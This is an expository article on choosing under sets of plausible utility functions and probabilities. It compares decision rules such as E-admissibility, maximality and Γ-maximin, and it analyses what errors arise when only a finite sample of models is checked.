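# Approximating the admissible actions of an agent with many plausible utility functions by a finite sample

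## Deciding with a set of utility functions

Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, an agent picks the option whose consequences are best on average, given one probability function and one utility function. Many agents cannot honestly supply a single utility function. They may care about two things with no exact exchange rate between them, or act for several people who disagree. Such an agent can keep every utility function it finds plausible and use a decision rule to identify the admissible options, meaning those that are rationally permitted. The set of plausible functions is usually infinite, but a computer works through them one at a time, so in practice someone picks a finite sample and hopes that it yields the same admissible options as the full set.

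### Options, states and expected utility

An agent's menu, D, is the set of options open to it in one decision. An option's outcome depends on the state of the world, which the agent does not know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a cook deciding whether to crack one more egg into an omelette. The egg is either fresh or rotten, so there are two states. Cracking it leads to a large omelette if it is fresh and a ruined one if it is rotten, while leaving it out leads to a small omelette in both states.

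A utility function u gives each consequence a number, with higher numbers for better consequences. The expected utility of an option d is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability p(s) of each state s:

E(d) = Σ p(s) · u(d, s)

Suppose a large omelette is worth 1, a small one 0.6 and a ruined one 0, and the cook gives the egg a 90% chance of being fresh. Cracking it has expected utility 0.9 and leaving it out has 0.6, so the cook should crack it. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant changes no preference, so the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Setting the worst consequence to 0 and the best to 1 is a convenient way to make the numbers of different utility functions comparable.

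Now suppose the cook can't say whether a small omelette is worth 0.6 or 0.95. Cracking the egg is better at 0.6 and leaving it out is better at 0.95, so the cook can't settle the choice by doing the arithmetic more carefully.

A model here is a probability distribution P over the states paired with a utility function U, and it represents one plausible way of valuing the options. The model set, M, contains all the models that the agent regards as plausible. Troffaes (2009), in *Finite Approximations to Coherent Choice*, starts from such a set, which can be finite or infinite. The agent need not combine every P with every U. For example, two advisers, each with their own beliefs and values, give a set of two pairs, although mixing and matching would produce four. Troffaes counts an option as optimal if it has the highest expected utility under at least one pair, which is one of several rules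 in use.

He soon fixes a single utility function and lets only the probabilities vary, which leaves a set of probability distributions called a credal set. Much of the theory of imprecise probability concerns this case, so an agent that is uncertain about its values needs some way to adapt its results.

### Why hold a set

Expected utility theory includes the axiom of completeness, which says that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who has no preference between a career in the military and a career as a priest. A slightly higher military salary usually wouldn't settle the matter, as it would if the person were indifferent. The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1962 how to represent preferences with gaps of this kind, by taking all the utility functions that respect the preferences the agent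 does have. Where the agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them, some functions in the set rank the first higher and others rank the second higher.

Isaac Levi argued in *Hard Choices* (1986) that agents often have to act before they have balanced their competing values, and that a rational act then need only be admissible. Weirich (2021), in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, likewise represents an agent's state of mind by a set of probability-utility pairs and permits any act that is best under at least one pair. He holds that no consideration supports a stricter requirement, so long as the description of each outcome includes the risk the agent ran.

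An agent may also have many plausible utility functions for more mundane reasons. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) lists partial information about the decision maker's preferences, limits on her powers of discrimination, and disagreement among members of a group. *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) describes a company that knows its customers only through survey answers and a few observed purchases, which are too little to determine a full ranking. It also mentions a person who can rank familiar outcomes but not unfamiliar ones. The usual reason for using a set of probabilities is scarce evidence. When a stranger has pulled a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, it is hard to defend any exact probability that toothpaste comes next.

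Some philosophers instead hold that there is always a fact about which option is better, and the agent merely has trouble finding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view epistemicism. On this view, the agent can assign probabilities to the candidate utility functions and maximise their weighted average, a single function that replaces the set. This seems reasonable for the company, if its data can support such probabilities. It is less useful for Levi's agent, who has no hidden ranking to be uncertain about. The average also depends on how each function is scaled. Multiplying one function by ten doesn't change its ranking of the options, but gives it ten times the weight in the average. Rescaling every function to run from 0 to 1 removes this ambiguity, but the choice of that scale is only a convention.

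### The value vector

Fix a menu with n options, d₁ to dₙ. The value vector of a model m is the list of expected utilities that it gives to them:

v(m) = (Eₘ(d₁), …, Eₘ(dₙ))

The cook's two models have the value vectors (0.9, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.95), with cracking the egg listed first.

For a fixed menu, a model affects the choice only through this list. Under the definition in Troffaes, an option d is optimal if there is a model m such that Eₘ(d) ≥ Eₘ(e) for every e in D, and every number in that condition is an entry of v(m). The other rules for sets of models also work by comparing such entries. Two models with the same value vector are therefore interchangeable, even if their beliefs and values differ. Suppose one cook gives the egg a 75% chance of being fresh and values a large omelette at 0.8, on a scale that includes better meals. Another gives the egg a 60% chance and values a large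 omelette at 1. Cracking the egg is worth 0.6 to both. If they also agree about the small omelette, dropping either one from the model set does not affect the choice.

A model may involve thousands of states and a complicated utility function, but on a menu of three options, only the three values it assigns to them matter. A finite sample therefore only has to represent the model set's value vectors.

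A sample that gives the right admissible options on one menu may fail on another, because models that agree about three options can disagree about a fourth. In *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved a strong version of this for agents with one utility function and a set of probabilities, called a credal set. They count an option as admissible if it is best under at least one member of the set, and for any two different credal sets they construct a finite menu on which the admissible options differ. So leaving even one distribution out of a credal set changes which options are admissible on some menu.

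### Weights that act like probabilities

Suppose now that the agent has k objectives, such as low cost and little harm to wildlife. Each consequence gets a score between 0 and 1 on each objective, and its utility is a weighted sum of the scores, with weights w₁ to wₖ that are never negative and add up to 1. Hold the probabilities of the states fixed and write sᵢ(d) for the expected score of option d on objective i. Because an average of sums is a sum of averages, the expected utility of d is

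E(d) = w₁s₁(d) + … + wₖsₖ(d)

This is the formula for expected utility again, with objectives in place of states and weights in place of probabilities. Algebraically, the agent could just as well be unsure "which objective counts". A set of plausible weight vectors is then a credal set over k objectives, so theorems about credal sets with a fixed utility function, including those in Troffaes, hold for it after a change of names. More generally, Nau notes that when only an agent's utilities are imprecise, the roles of probability and utility are "merely reversed". The formula also covers an agent with k rival utility functions who finds every weighted mixture of them plausible.

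Where would such a set of weights come from? According to Troffaes and Sahlin (2017), in *Imprecise Swing Weighting for Multi-Attribute Utility Elicitation Based on Partial Preferences*, people can often score each attribute separately without much trouble but find it much harder to fix the weights. The two authors start from a standard method, swing weighting, and restate it in terms of lotteries:

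1. Imagine an outcome that is worst on every objective.
2. For each objective i, imagine raising that objective alone from worst to best. Call this its swing, and find the objective whose swing is the most valuable.
3. Find the probability αᵢ at which the agent is indifferent between having swing i for certain and having the most valuable swing with probability αᵢ.
4. Divide each αᵢ by the sum of them all. The result is the weight wᵢ.

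If there are two objectives and the agent answers 0.5 for the lesser one, its weight is 1/3 and the other's is 2/3. An agent who can't name an exact αᵢ can give a lower and an upper bound. Troffaes and Sahlin generalise the method so that each bound becomes a linear constraint on the weights, as long as the scores are precise. The plausible weights then fill a region with flat sides.

Weights on objectives are only partly like probabilities. Each weight depends on the range of outcomes being scored, so if the range of possible costs doubles and the scores are rescaled to fit, the old weight on cost is no longer right. Nau notes a similar difficulty for probabilities, since an agent who cares more about what happens in one state behaves just like an agent who thinks that state more likely. The weighted sum is also a restrictive assumption that is easy to criticise, as Troffaes and Sahlin concede.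 It cannot represent an agent for whom two objectives are worth little unless both are met.

### When beliefs and values both vary

A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. When the utility function is fixed, expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so a convex credal set produces a convex set of value vectors. A convex set of weights does the same when the probabilities are fixed. When both vary, the set of value vectors may not be convex, because expected utility multiplies the probabilities by the weights.

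When both probabilities and utilities are uncertain, the midpoint between two plausible value vectors may not match any plausible model. Let p be the probability that it rains, and let u be the utility of a silver medal, where gold is worth 1 and no medal is worth 0. The agent finds every combination of p and u between 0.2 and 0.8 plausible. One option gives gold if it rains and nothing otherwise, so it is worth p. Another gives silver for certain, so it is worth u. A third gives silver if it rains and nothing otherwise, so it is worth pu. The value vector is (p, u, pu). Setting p and u both to 0.2 gives (0.2, 0.2, 0.04), and setting both to 0.8 gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.64). The midpoint is (0.5, 0.5, 0.34), which matches no model because pu is 0.25 when p and u are both 0.5.

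The same product turns up in applied work. Troffaes and Sahlin compare six ways of dealing with an invasive species in a water system, using five attributes and, for the sake of illustration, invented bounds on the chance of success. One option is to drain the water, then dredge and sieve what remains. If θ is its chance of success, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7, their scores give it the value

⅔θ(w₁ + w₂) + w₃ + ⅔w₄

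where w₁ and w₂ are the weights on biotic impact and on how long the impacts last, the two attributes that suffer if eradication fails. Since θ multiplies the weights, problems of this kind call for quadratic programming, which is harder in general than the linear kind.

Seidenfeld and colleagues give a reason not to fill the gaps in the set by adding every mixture. Suppose every distribution that the agent finds plausible treats two events as independent. A mixture of two such distributions will often make the events dependent, and then news about one event can seem valuable for a decision that depends only on the other. The agent would be relying on distributions that it had ruled out. Nau adds that a set of probability-utility pairs is typically nonconvex and can even consist of separate pieces.

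### An example with two objectives

The simplest useful case has two objectives, with weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second. The agent regards every w from 0.3 to 0.7 as plausible. At w = 0.3, a full swing on the first objective is worth as much as a 3/7 chance (about 43%) of a full swing on the second. At w = 0.7, the objectives' roles are reversed. The agent chooses among three options.

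| Option | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Value | At w = 0.3 | At w = 0.5 | At w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | w | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 − w | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | c | c | c | c | c | c |

A and B each do perfectly on one objective and fail on the other. C is a compromise, worth c whatever the weights are. The value vector is (w, 1 − w, c), and as w goes from 0.3 to 0.7, it moves along a straight line from (0.3, 0.7, c) to (0.7, 0.3, c).

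Seidenfeld and colleagues use almost the same menu, but with two states instead of two objectives. Their compromise option is worth 0.4 in both states, and the probability of the second state lies anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Three well-known decision rules disagree about which options are admissible.

With one weight and three options, we can work out by hand which options are best at every w. This is impractical with twenty objectives when each score comes from a slow simulation. Troffaes ends his paper by suggesting that one could draw members of the credal set at random, solve an ordinary decision problem for each and collect the optimal options, but he leaves open how large the sample has to be. In the example, this means trying a few values of w and ignoring the rest of the interval, which raises the question of what the agent loses by doing so.

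## Four rules for what is admissible

Four rules for choosing with a set of models recur in the literature on imprecise probability. If the set contains only one model, all four reduce to maximising expected utility.

### The rules

E-admissibility, the rule that Troffaes uses in his work on finite approximations, permits an option d if it is best on the whole menu under at least one model:

there is an m in M such that, for every e in D, Eₘ(d) ≥ Eₘ(e)

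A model like this is a witness for d. Levi introduced the rule for convex sets of probabilities and utilities. Seidenfeld and colleagues drop the convexity requirement and call their version coherent choice. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) applies the rule to any non-empty set of probabilities and keeps Levi's name for it.

Maximality permits d unless some single rival beats it under every model. In other words, d is maximal if

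for every e in D, there is an m in M such that Eₘ(d) ≥ Eₘ(e)

Interval dominance looks only at the range of values that each option takes over the model set. It rejects an option whose highest value is below some rival's lowest value, so d survives if

for every e in D, maxₘ Eₘ(d) ≥ minₘ Eₘ(e)

The two sides of this inequality may come from different models.

Γ-maximin picks the option whose worst value, minₘ Eₘ(d), is highest. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares this to a game against an opponent who chooses whichever model hurts the agent most.

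Γ-maximin usually leaves one option, and the other rules often leave several. The agent need not be indifferent between the options that remain. *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* (Bradley, 2015) compares such rules to how a vegetarian reads a menu. The vegetarian rejects every dish with meat, but may still like some of the remaining dishes much more than others.

### The rules applied

In the example with two objectives, A is worth w, B is worth 1 − w and C is worth c, where w can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. The rules give these choice sets:

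| Rule | c = 0.55 | c = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | A, B, C | A, B |
| Maximality | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Interval dominance | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Γ-maximin | C | C |

At c = 0.55, C is best when w is between 0.45 and 0.55, B is best below that range and A is best above it, so all three have witnesses. At c = 0.45, C has no witness, because either A or B is worth at least 0.5 at every w. C is still maximal, because neither A nor B beats it at every w. A is worse than C when w is below 0.45, and B is worse than C when w is above 0.55. Γ-maximin picks C in both cases, because A and B can each be worth as little as 0.3.

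Interval dominance and maximality give the same answer here, but in an example from Troffaes all four rules give different answers. A coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.7, and the agent can take one of six bets. The table gives each bet's payoffs in utility and the range of its expected utility.

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Lowest | Highest | Rules that permit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
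| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Maximality, interval dominance, Γ-maximin |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | Interval dominance |

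Bet 2 is best when the probability of heads is below 0.4, bet 3 is best from there up to 2/3, and bet 1 is best above that. Bet 5 is like C. It is always worth 2.35, and at every probability some other bet is worth at least 2.4, but it isn't always the same bet. Bet 6 is worse than bet 1 at every probability in the range, so it isn't maximal. Interval dominance doesn't rule it out, because its highest value, 2.78, is above every other bet's lowest value. Interval dominance does rule out bet 4, because it is never worth more than 2.30, which is less than bet 5 is always worth.

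### How the rules nest

Every E-admissible option is maximal, and every maximal option survives interval dominance. Troffaes proves this for sets of probabilities, and the argument carries over to models in general:

1. If d is E-admissible, it has a witness. Under that model no rival beats d, so no rival beats d under every model, and d is maximal.
2. If d is maximal, then for any rival e there is a model m with Eₘ(d) ≥ Eₘ(e). The highest value of d is at least Eₘ(d), and the lowest value of e is at most Eₘ(e), so e's range can't lie entirely above d's.

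An option that Γ-maximin picks is also maximal, as long as the worst values are attained. Suppose Γ-maximin picked d, but another option e beat d under every model. Then e would beat d under the model that is worst for e, so e's worst value would be higher than d's, and Γ-maximin would not have picked d. But an option that Γ-maximin picks need not be E-admissible, as C and bet 5 show.

The condition about worst values matters when the model set leaves out its boundary. Suppose the agent rules out w = 0.3 but keeps every w just above it, and that C is worth exactly 0.3. A is then better than C under every model, but 0.3 is the greatest lower bound for both, so they tie under Γ-maximin. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) gives a similar example and concludes that Γ-maximin needs a closed set of probabilities,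 which is a set that includes its boundary.

### One model for all rivals, or one for each

The definitions of E-admissibility and maximality contain the same inequality, Eₘ(d) ≥ Eₘ(e), and differ only in the order of the quantifiers before it. E-admissibility requires a single model under which d does at least as well as every rival, while maximality allows a different model for each rival. When c = 0.45, C is better than A at w = 0.3 and better than B at w = 0.7, but no single w makes it better than both.

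Bradley describes the models as members of a committee. Under E-admissibility, the choice set contains every member's favourite. Under maximality, the committee rules out an option only when every member prefers the same alternative to it. At c = 0.45, C is not E-admissible because it is nobody's favourite, but it is maximal because the members don't all prefer the same alternative to it.

When the menu has two options, each has only one rival, so the order makes no difference and the rules agree. In the three-option example, they disagree about C only when c is at least 0.3 and less than 0.5. If c is 0.5 or more, C has a witness, and if c is less than 0.3, both A and B beat C at every w.

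### Letting the agent toss a coin

Suppose the agent may toss a fair coin and take A if it lands heads and B if it lands tails. The expected utility of this plan is

½w + ½(1 − w) = 0.5

whatever w is. At c = 0.45, the coin toss beats C under every model, so once the agent adds it to the menu, C is no longer maximal. The coin need not even be fair, as any chance of A between 37.5% and 62.5% will do. In Troffaes's example, taking bet 2 with probability 20% and bet 3 with probability 80% is worth 2.4 at every probability of heads, which beats bet 5.

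Randomizing among its rivals can't beat an E-admissible option under every plausible utility function. Under the option's witness, each rival is worth at most as much as the option, so any average of the rivals is too. For example, when c = 0.55, every mixture of A and B is worth 0.5 at w = 0.5, which is less than c.

Seidenfeld and colleagues trace the general result to a theorem that David Pearce published in 1984. If an option on a finite menu is not best under any probability distribution over a finite set of states, some mixture of the options is better in every state. Peter Walley proved a version for credal sets. According to Schervish and colleagues, his theorem makes E-admissibility and maximality equivalent when the credal set is convex and closed and the set of options is convex, as it is when the agent may randomise freely.

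The proof works by swapping the order of "for every" and "there is". Take a finite menu, let q be a mixture of its options, and let g(q, m) be the value of q minus the value of d under model m. If d is not E-admissible, then under each model some option beats it:

for every m, max over q of g(q, m) > 0

Suppose that the set of value vectors is compact, meaning closed and bounded. The smallest of these maxima is then still above zero. Suppose also that this set is convex. Since g is linear in the mixture and in the value vector, John von Neumann's minimax theorem allows us to exchange the minimum and the maximum:

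min over m of max over q of g(q, m) = max over q of min over m of g(q, m)

The right-hand side is therefore above zero too, so one mixture beats d under every model.

Both conditions are necessary. To see why convexity is needed, consider an agent with only two advisers, who put w at 0.3 and 0.7, and suppose the agent has no reason to take the weights in between seriously. Let c = 0.55. C is not E-admissible, since one adviser prefers B and the other prefers A. A mixture beats C on the first adviser's weights only if it includes A with probability below 37.5%, and on the second's only if that probability is above 62.5%. No mixture meets both requirements, so C remains maximal even when the agent can randomise. The rules may also disagree when both the agent's beliefs and its values vary, since its set of value vectors may have similar gaps.

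Schervish and colleagues show why closure matters with a convex credal set over three states that is missing part of its boundary. One option is always worth 0.2. A second pays 1 in the first state and nothing otherwise. A third pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2 in the three states. The third option is not best under any distribution in the set, yet no mixture of the other two beats it under all of them. Adding the distribution (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), under which all three options tie, makes the third option E-admissible.

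### Rescaling the models separately

The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so changing them in one model should not affect which options are admissible. E-admissibility and maximality meet this requirement because they compare options only within a model, and rescaling a model doesn't change which option has the higher value. Interval dominance and Γ-maximin compare values from different models, so they need a common scale.

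If we add 0.7 − w to all three values under each model in the example with c = 0.45, the ranking and margins under each model stay the same. But A is now worth 0.7 under every model, while the worst values of B and C are 0.3 and 0.45, so Γ-maximin switches from C to A. If we instead add w − 0.3, B is worth 0.7 under every model and Γ-maximin picks B. Γ-maximin can therefore pick any of the three options, depending on each model's zero point, which is arbitrary.

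Interval dominance has the same problem. Let A⁻ be a slightly worse version of A that scores 0.9 on the first objective and 0 on the second, and so is worth 0.9w. On the original scale, A⁻ survives interval dominance, because its highest value is 0.63 and no option is guaranteed more than 0.45. If we add 0.7 − w to every value, A is worth 0.7 and A⁻ is worth at most 0.67, so interval dominance rejects A⁻. Maximality rejects A⁻ on either scale. With a finite menu and a compact set of value vectors, an option fails to be maximal exactly when some choice of zero points would make it fail interval dominance. If a rival beats the option under every model, it fails when we choose the zero points so that the rival has the same value under every model.

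An agent with one utility function and many probability distributions doesn't have this problem, because all its models share a scale. With many utility functions, a common scale needs some justification. Scaling every function to run from 0 to 1 is easiest to justify if all the models have the same best and worst consequences. In the example, these would be a perfect score on both objectives and a zero on both, and the scaling would give the original numbers.

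"Scale everything from 0 to 1" is ambiguous, however. It could mean scaling only the options on the menu, so that under each model the best of A, B and C gets 1 and the worst gets 0. At c = 0.45, each option is the worst for some w, so all three have a worst value of 0 and Γ-maximin can't separate them. When the utility functions belong to different people, it is also unclear what it would mean for one person's 0.4 to be worse than another's 0.5.

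### Objections to Γ-maximin

Γ-maximin has the practical advantage of ranking all the options. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, report that practical methods for sets of probabilities have mostly used rules that do this. Troffaes considers Γ-maximin appropriate for someone interested only in the most pessimistic solution.

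This pessimism can make an agent give up a much better chance of winning for a tiny guaranteed sum. Bradley imagines a coin about which the agent knows nothing. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Another pays £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads, plus a tiny sum (say, a penny) whatever happens. The first bet could be worth nothing and the second is worth at least a penny, so Γ-maximin picks the second.

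An agent using Γ-maximin may also plan one action and then choose another once it learns which menu it faces. Let c = 0.45 again, and suppose that a fair coin determines whether the agent chooses from {A, C} or from {B, C}. On either menu, an agent using Γ-maximin picks C and gets 0.45. Planning to take A from the first menu and B from the second gives 0.5 under every model. An agent who uses Γ-maximin to compare the two plans will therefore choose the second, even though Γ-maximin rejects A on the first menu and B on the second. Kikuti and colleagues discuss a similar decision tree from Seidenfeld, in which an agent using Γ-maximin at the later choices discards the actions that make up the better strategy.

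In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) call a decision theory self-undermining if it rules out every way of following its own recommendations. They show that Γ-maximin is self-undermining for some kinds of uncertainty about which menu the agent will face. A defender could reply that the coin toss changes the situation, because A and B hedge each other before the toss, but the agent can have only one of them afterwards. That explains why the agent's preference changes, but the agent would still pay to bind itself in advance.

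### E-admissibility against maximality

The remaining dispute is about options like C at c = 0.45. Levi would reject it, and so would Seidenfeld and colleagues, who note that Leonard Savage called such an option "superfluous" in 1954. Walley is the best-known advocate of maximality, although *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) traces the rule to Aumann's work in the 1960s.

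The simplest argument for E-admissibility is that choosing C is a mistake however the agent weighs its objectives, because for each plausible w, some other option is better. The coin toss strengthens the argument because it is a single option that is better than C for every plausible w. Troffaes takes this as a reason to doubt whether bet 5 should count as optimal.

Bradley objects that if the agent is choosing from A, B and C, it shouldn't matter that C would look bad on a larger menu that includes mixtures. This seems right when the agent can't randomise, perhaps because it must announce its choice in advance and justify it. But most agents can randomise, for instance by tossing a coin. The coin toss then belongs on the menu, and maximality rejects C as well. So the argument from mixtures has little force on the menus where the rules disagree, unless one already accepts that an admissible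 option needs a witness.

Bradley's own argument for maximality uses union consistency, the principle that if a rule permits an option from each of two menus, it should also permit that option from the two menus combined. Someone who would choose steak over fish, and steak over chicken, should be willing to choose steak when all three are available. E-admissibility violates this principle because, at c = 0.45, it permits C from {A, C} and from {B, C}, but not from {A, B, C}. Maximality satisfies it because it compares an option with each rival separately, and every rival in the combined menu was already in one of the two smaller menus.

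A defender of E-admissibility can accept the violation and explain it. C is reasonable next to A because w might be low, and reasonable next to B because w might be high, but w can't be both low and high. The steak example is persuasive because we imagine a diner with one fixed ranking, who has no such conflict. Elsewhere, arguing against a different principle, Bradley borrows a case from Robert Sugden in which a fast car wins a head-to-head race but a more manoeuvrable car wins when there are other cars on the track. If the fast car would also beat each of the other cars one on one, the case violates union consistency too, yet it doesn't seem irrational.

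Bradley also notes that the stricter rule doesn't remove the options we would most want it to. Neither rule rejects the bet on ten heads plus a penny, since it is the best bet if the coin always lands tails. He concludes that being maximal is necessary but not sufficient for a choice to be rational, which is compatible with thinking that C is usually a poor choice.

E-admissibility can distinguish between states of mind that maximality treats alike, which counts in its favour. A rival beats an option under every model in a set exactly when it does so under every mixture of those models. Maximality therefore gives the same answers for the two advisers, who accept only 0.3 and 0.7, as for an agent who also accepts every weight in between. E-admissibility gives different answers at c = 0.55, where C is admissible only for the agent who accepts the middle weights. Schervish and colleagues show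 that in their three-state example, E-admissibility can even reveal that a single distribution is missing from the boundary, while maximality can't. The difference between the rules matters here only if the agent means something by leaving those models out.

Axioms don't settle the dispute either. De Bock gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a pattern of choices to come from E-admissibility, and another set for maximality. It is still open which of these conditions rationality requires, and that again depends on how to treat mixtures and combined menus.

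Weirich calls his version of E-admissibility the Permissive Principle of Choice. He claims, against rules like Γ-maximin, that nothing supports a stricter requirement. If an agent prefers C because it is safe, Weirich thinks the agent should count the risk of A and B as part of their outcomes, which lowers their value and may give C a witness. But maximality is looser than Weirich's principle, so even if nothing stricter is justified, C could still be permissible without a witness.

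The work by Pettigrew and colleagues makes the difference between the rules look smaller. For the two uncertain menus, E-admissibility and maximality each permit C from either menu, but both reject the plan of taking C from both, because taking A and B is worth more at every w. Neither rule undermines itself as Γ-maximin does, since some of the plans it permits menu by menu are still permitted when the rule is applied to whole plans. Pettigrew and colleagues also consider an agent with precise probabilities over a sufficiently broad range of possible menus. Maximality then permits only plans that almost surely maximise expected utility under a single probability function. Such an agent can't plan to take C from {A, B, C} at c = 0.45 under either rule, even though maximality permits C when that menu is considered alone.

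## What a finite subset of models gets right and wrong

Suppose the agent uses only a finite sample S of the models in M and calculates every expected utility exactly, so that errors come only from the models it leaves out. Under E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance, the agent may then overlook a permissible option, but it will never accept a forbidden one. Under Γ-maximin, it may accept a forbidden option.

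### Sampling can only drop options

Let d be an option that survives when the agent applies one of these three rules to S.

1. Under E-admissibility, d has a witness in S. Every model in S is also in M, so d has the same witness in M.
2. Under maximality, S contains a model with Eₘ(d) ≥ Eₘ(e) for each rival e. These models are all in M too.
3. Under interval dominance, the highest value of d over S is at least the lowest value of e over S, for each rival e. Adding the rest of M can't lower d's highest value or raise e's lowest value, so the inequality still holds.

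In each case d also survives on M, so every option in the sampled choice set is in the true one. Troffaes likewise notes that, under these three rules, an agent with more determinate beliefs has fewer optimal options.

For E-admissibility, the result is easiest to see in a formula from Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, who write the choice set as a union. With models in place of their probability distributions, it reads

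C(D) = ⋃ Cₘ(D), taken over every m in M

where Cₘ(D) contains the options that are best under m alone. Sampling leaves some sets out of the union, which can't add anything to it. The agent can therefore test models one at a time and keep a running list of permissible options, without ever having to cross one off.

On a finite menu, each model ranks at least one option as best, so the list of permissible options is never empty. An agent that only wants some permissible option needs just one model from M, but it needs more if it wants to know what else is permissible.

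The proof requires every sampled model to belong to M. Suppose c = 0.72 in the example with two objectives. C is then the only permissible option, because A and B are worth at most 0.7 for any plausible w. If the agent tests w = 0.75, which is outside the plausible range, A scores highest and the agent wrongly permits it. The approximations in Troffaes can include distributions from outside the credal set, so his theorems have to allow for errors in both directions.

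Applying a looser rule to the sample does not reliably make up for missing models. Suppose the agent samples only 0.3 and 0.7. When c = 0.55, E-admissibility on the sample drops C, while maximality keeps it, as E-admissibility on the full set would. But when c = 0.45, maximality still keeps C, even though C is not best under any model in M. A better remedy is to accept options that are close to best under some sampled model.

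### When ties count

In the proofs above, a rival beats an option only if it is strictly better under every model. Bradley instead says that a rival dominates an option if it is worth at least as much under every model and more under at least one. With this definition, sampling can admit forbidden options, because the agent may leave out every model under which the rival is better.

Without the extra penny, Bradley's bets on one head and on ten heads in a row are worth p and p¹⁰, where p is the probability of heads and could be anything from 0 to 1. The bets tie at p = 0 and p = 1, and the first is better everywhere in between, so Bradley's rule forbids the second. An agent that tests only 0 and 1 finds two ties and permits both bets. Bradley also describes a version of E-admissibility that discards dominated options. When tested only at 0 and 1, it also wrongly permits the second bet, because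 that bet is tied for best at both values.

Under the strict definition, an option is rejected only if a condition holds for every model, so using fewer models makes rejection easier. Bradley's definition also requires a condition to hold for at least one model, which is less likely with fewer models.

Walley's version of maximality also rejects some tied options, but it is still safe to apply to a sample. As Schervish and colleagues note, it also rejects an option if another has at least as high a payoff in every state and a higher payoff in some state. With a single utility function, this condition depends on payoffs but not on probabilities, so it rejects the same options on S as on M. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (2019) omits the condition from its definition of maximality.

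In the coin example, an agent that draws p from a continuous distribution has zero probability of drawing exactly 0 or 1. The problem is more likely to affect an agent that deliberately tests extreme models.

### False unanimity

Let c = 0.45 and suppose the agent samples w only at 0.6 and 0.7. Under these two models, A is worth 0.6 and 0.7, B is worth 0.4 and 0.3, and C is worth 0.45 in both. A's lowest value is above every value of B and C, so all three rules leave only A. But on the full set, B is best whenever w is below 0.5.

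A rival that beats an option under every model in M also beats it under every model in S, but the converse can fail. So the sample preserves all the agreement between the models in M and may add agreement that doesn't hold across M. In terms of Bradley's committee, the agent treats agreement among the members present as agreement among the whole committee. A sample of one model gives the agent a complete ranking of the options, even if it adopted a set of models because it had no such ranking.

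The agent can't detect the problem from the sampled values, because it would have calculated the same numbers if the plausible weights ran only from 0.6 to 0.7. In that case, A would be the right answer.

Choosing A is still permissible. False unanimity does harm when the agent uses the agreement for something else, such as telling the people it acts for that A is better by all their standards, or deciding that it needn't consult them. It can also make interval dominance unreliable. Troffaes suggests this rule as a quick first step for finding the maximal or E-admissible options, because any option it rejects also fails those two rules. But if the agent estimates each option's range from a sample, this step can wrongly reject options like B.

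An agent that draws a new sample for each decision can even be led into a sure loss. Suppose it has B and can swap it for A at a cost of 0.15 in utility under every model:

1. The agent samples 0.6 and 0.7. A minus the cost is worth 0.45 and 0.55, while B is worth 0.4 and 0.3, so the agent concludes that it must swap.
2. It is then offered B back for another 0.15, and samples 0.3 and 0.4. Keeping A is now worth 0.15 and 0.25, while B minus both costs is worth 0.4 and 0.3, so it concludes that it must swap again.

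The agent ends up with what it had at the start, minus 0.3. Under the full model set, the agent may make each swap, considered alone, but doesn't have to make either. Keeping the same sample throughout prevents this particular loss, because every swap the agent thinks it must make is then an improvement under all the sampled models, and a series of such swaps can't leave it with a worse version of what it started with.

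### Γ-maximin errs in both directions

Keep c = 0.45, but let the sample contain 0.5 and 0.6.

| Option | Worst value in the sample | Worst value in the full set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Γ-maximin permits only C under the full set of utility functions, but an agent that applies the rule to the sample picks A and rules out C.

Leaving out models can raise an option's worst value but never lower it, and the increase differs between options. Here it is 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C. An option whose value is the same under every model gains nothing, so the errors favour options whose value depends heavily on the model, which are the ones a pessimistic agent is trying to avoid.

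Under Γ-maximin, the agent may also have to take back its answer as the sample grows. Adding w = 0.3 to the sample lowers A's worst value to 0.3, so the agent switches to C. Under the other three rules, an option that is permissible on the sample stays permissible however many models from M the agent adds.

Any option that Γ-maximin picks on a finite sample is maximal on that sample, and therefore on the full set. So sampling can make Γ-maximin pick the wrong option, but not one that some rival beats under every plausible model.

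### A few models are enough for one menu

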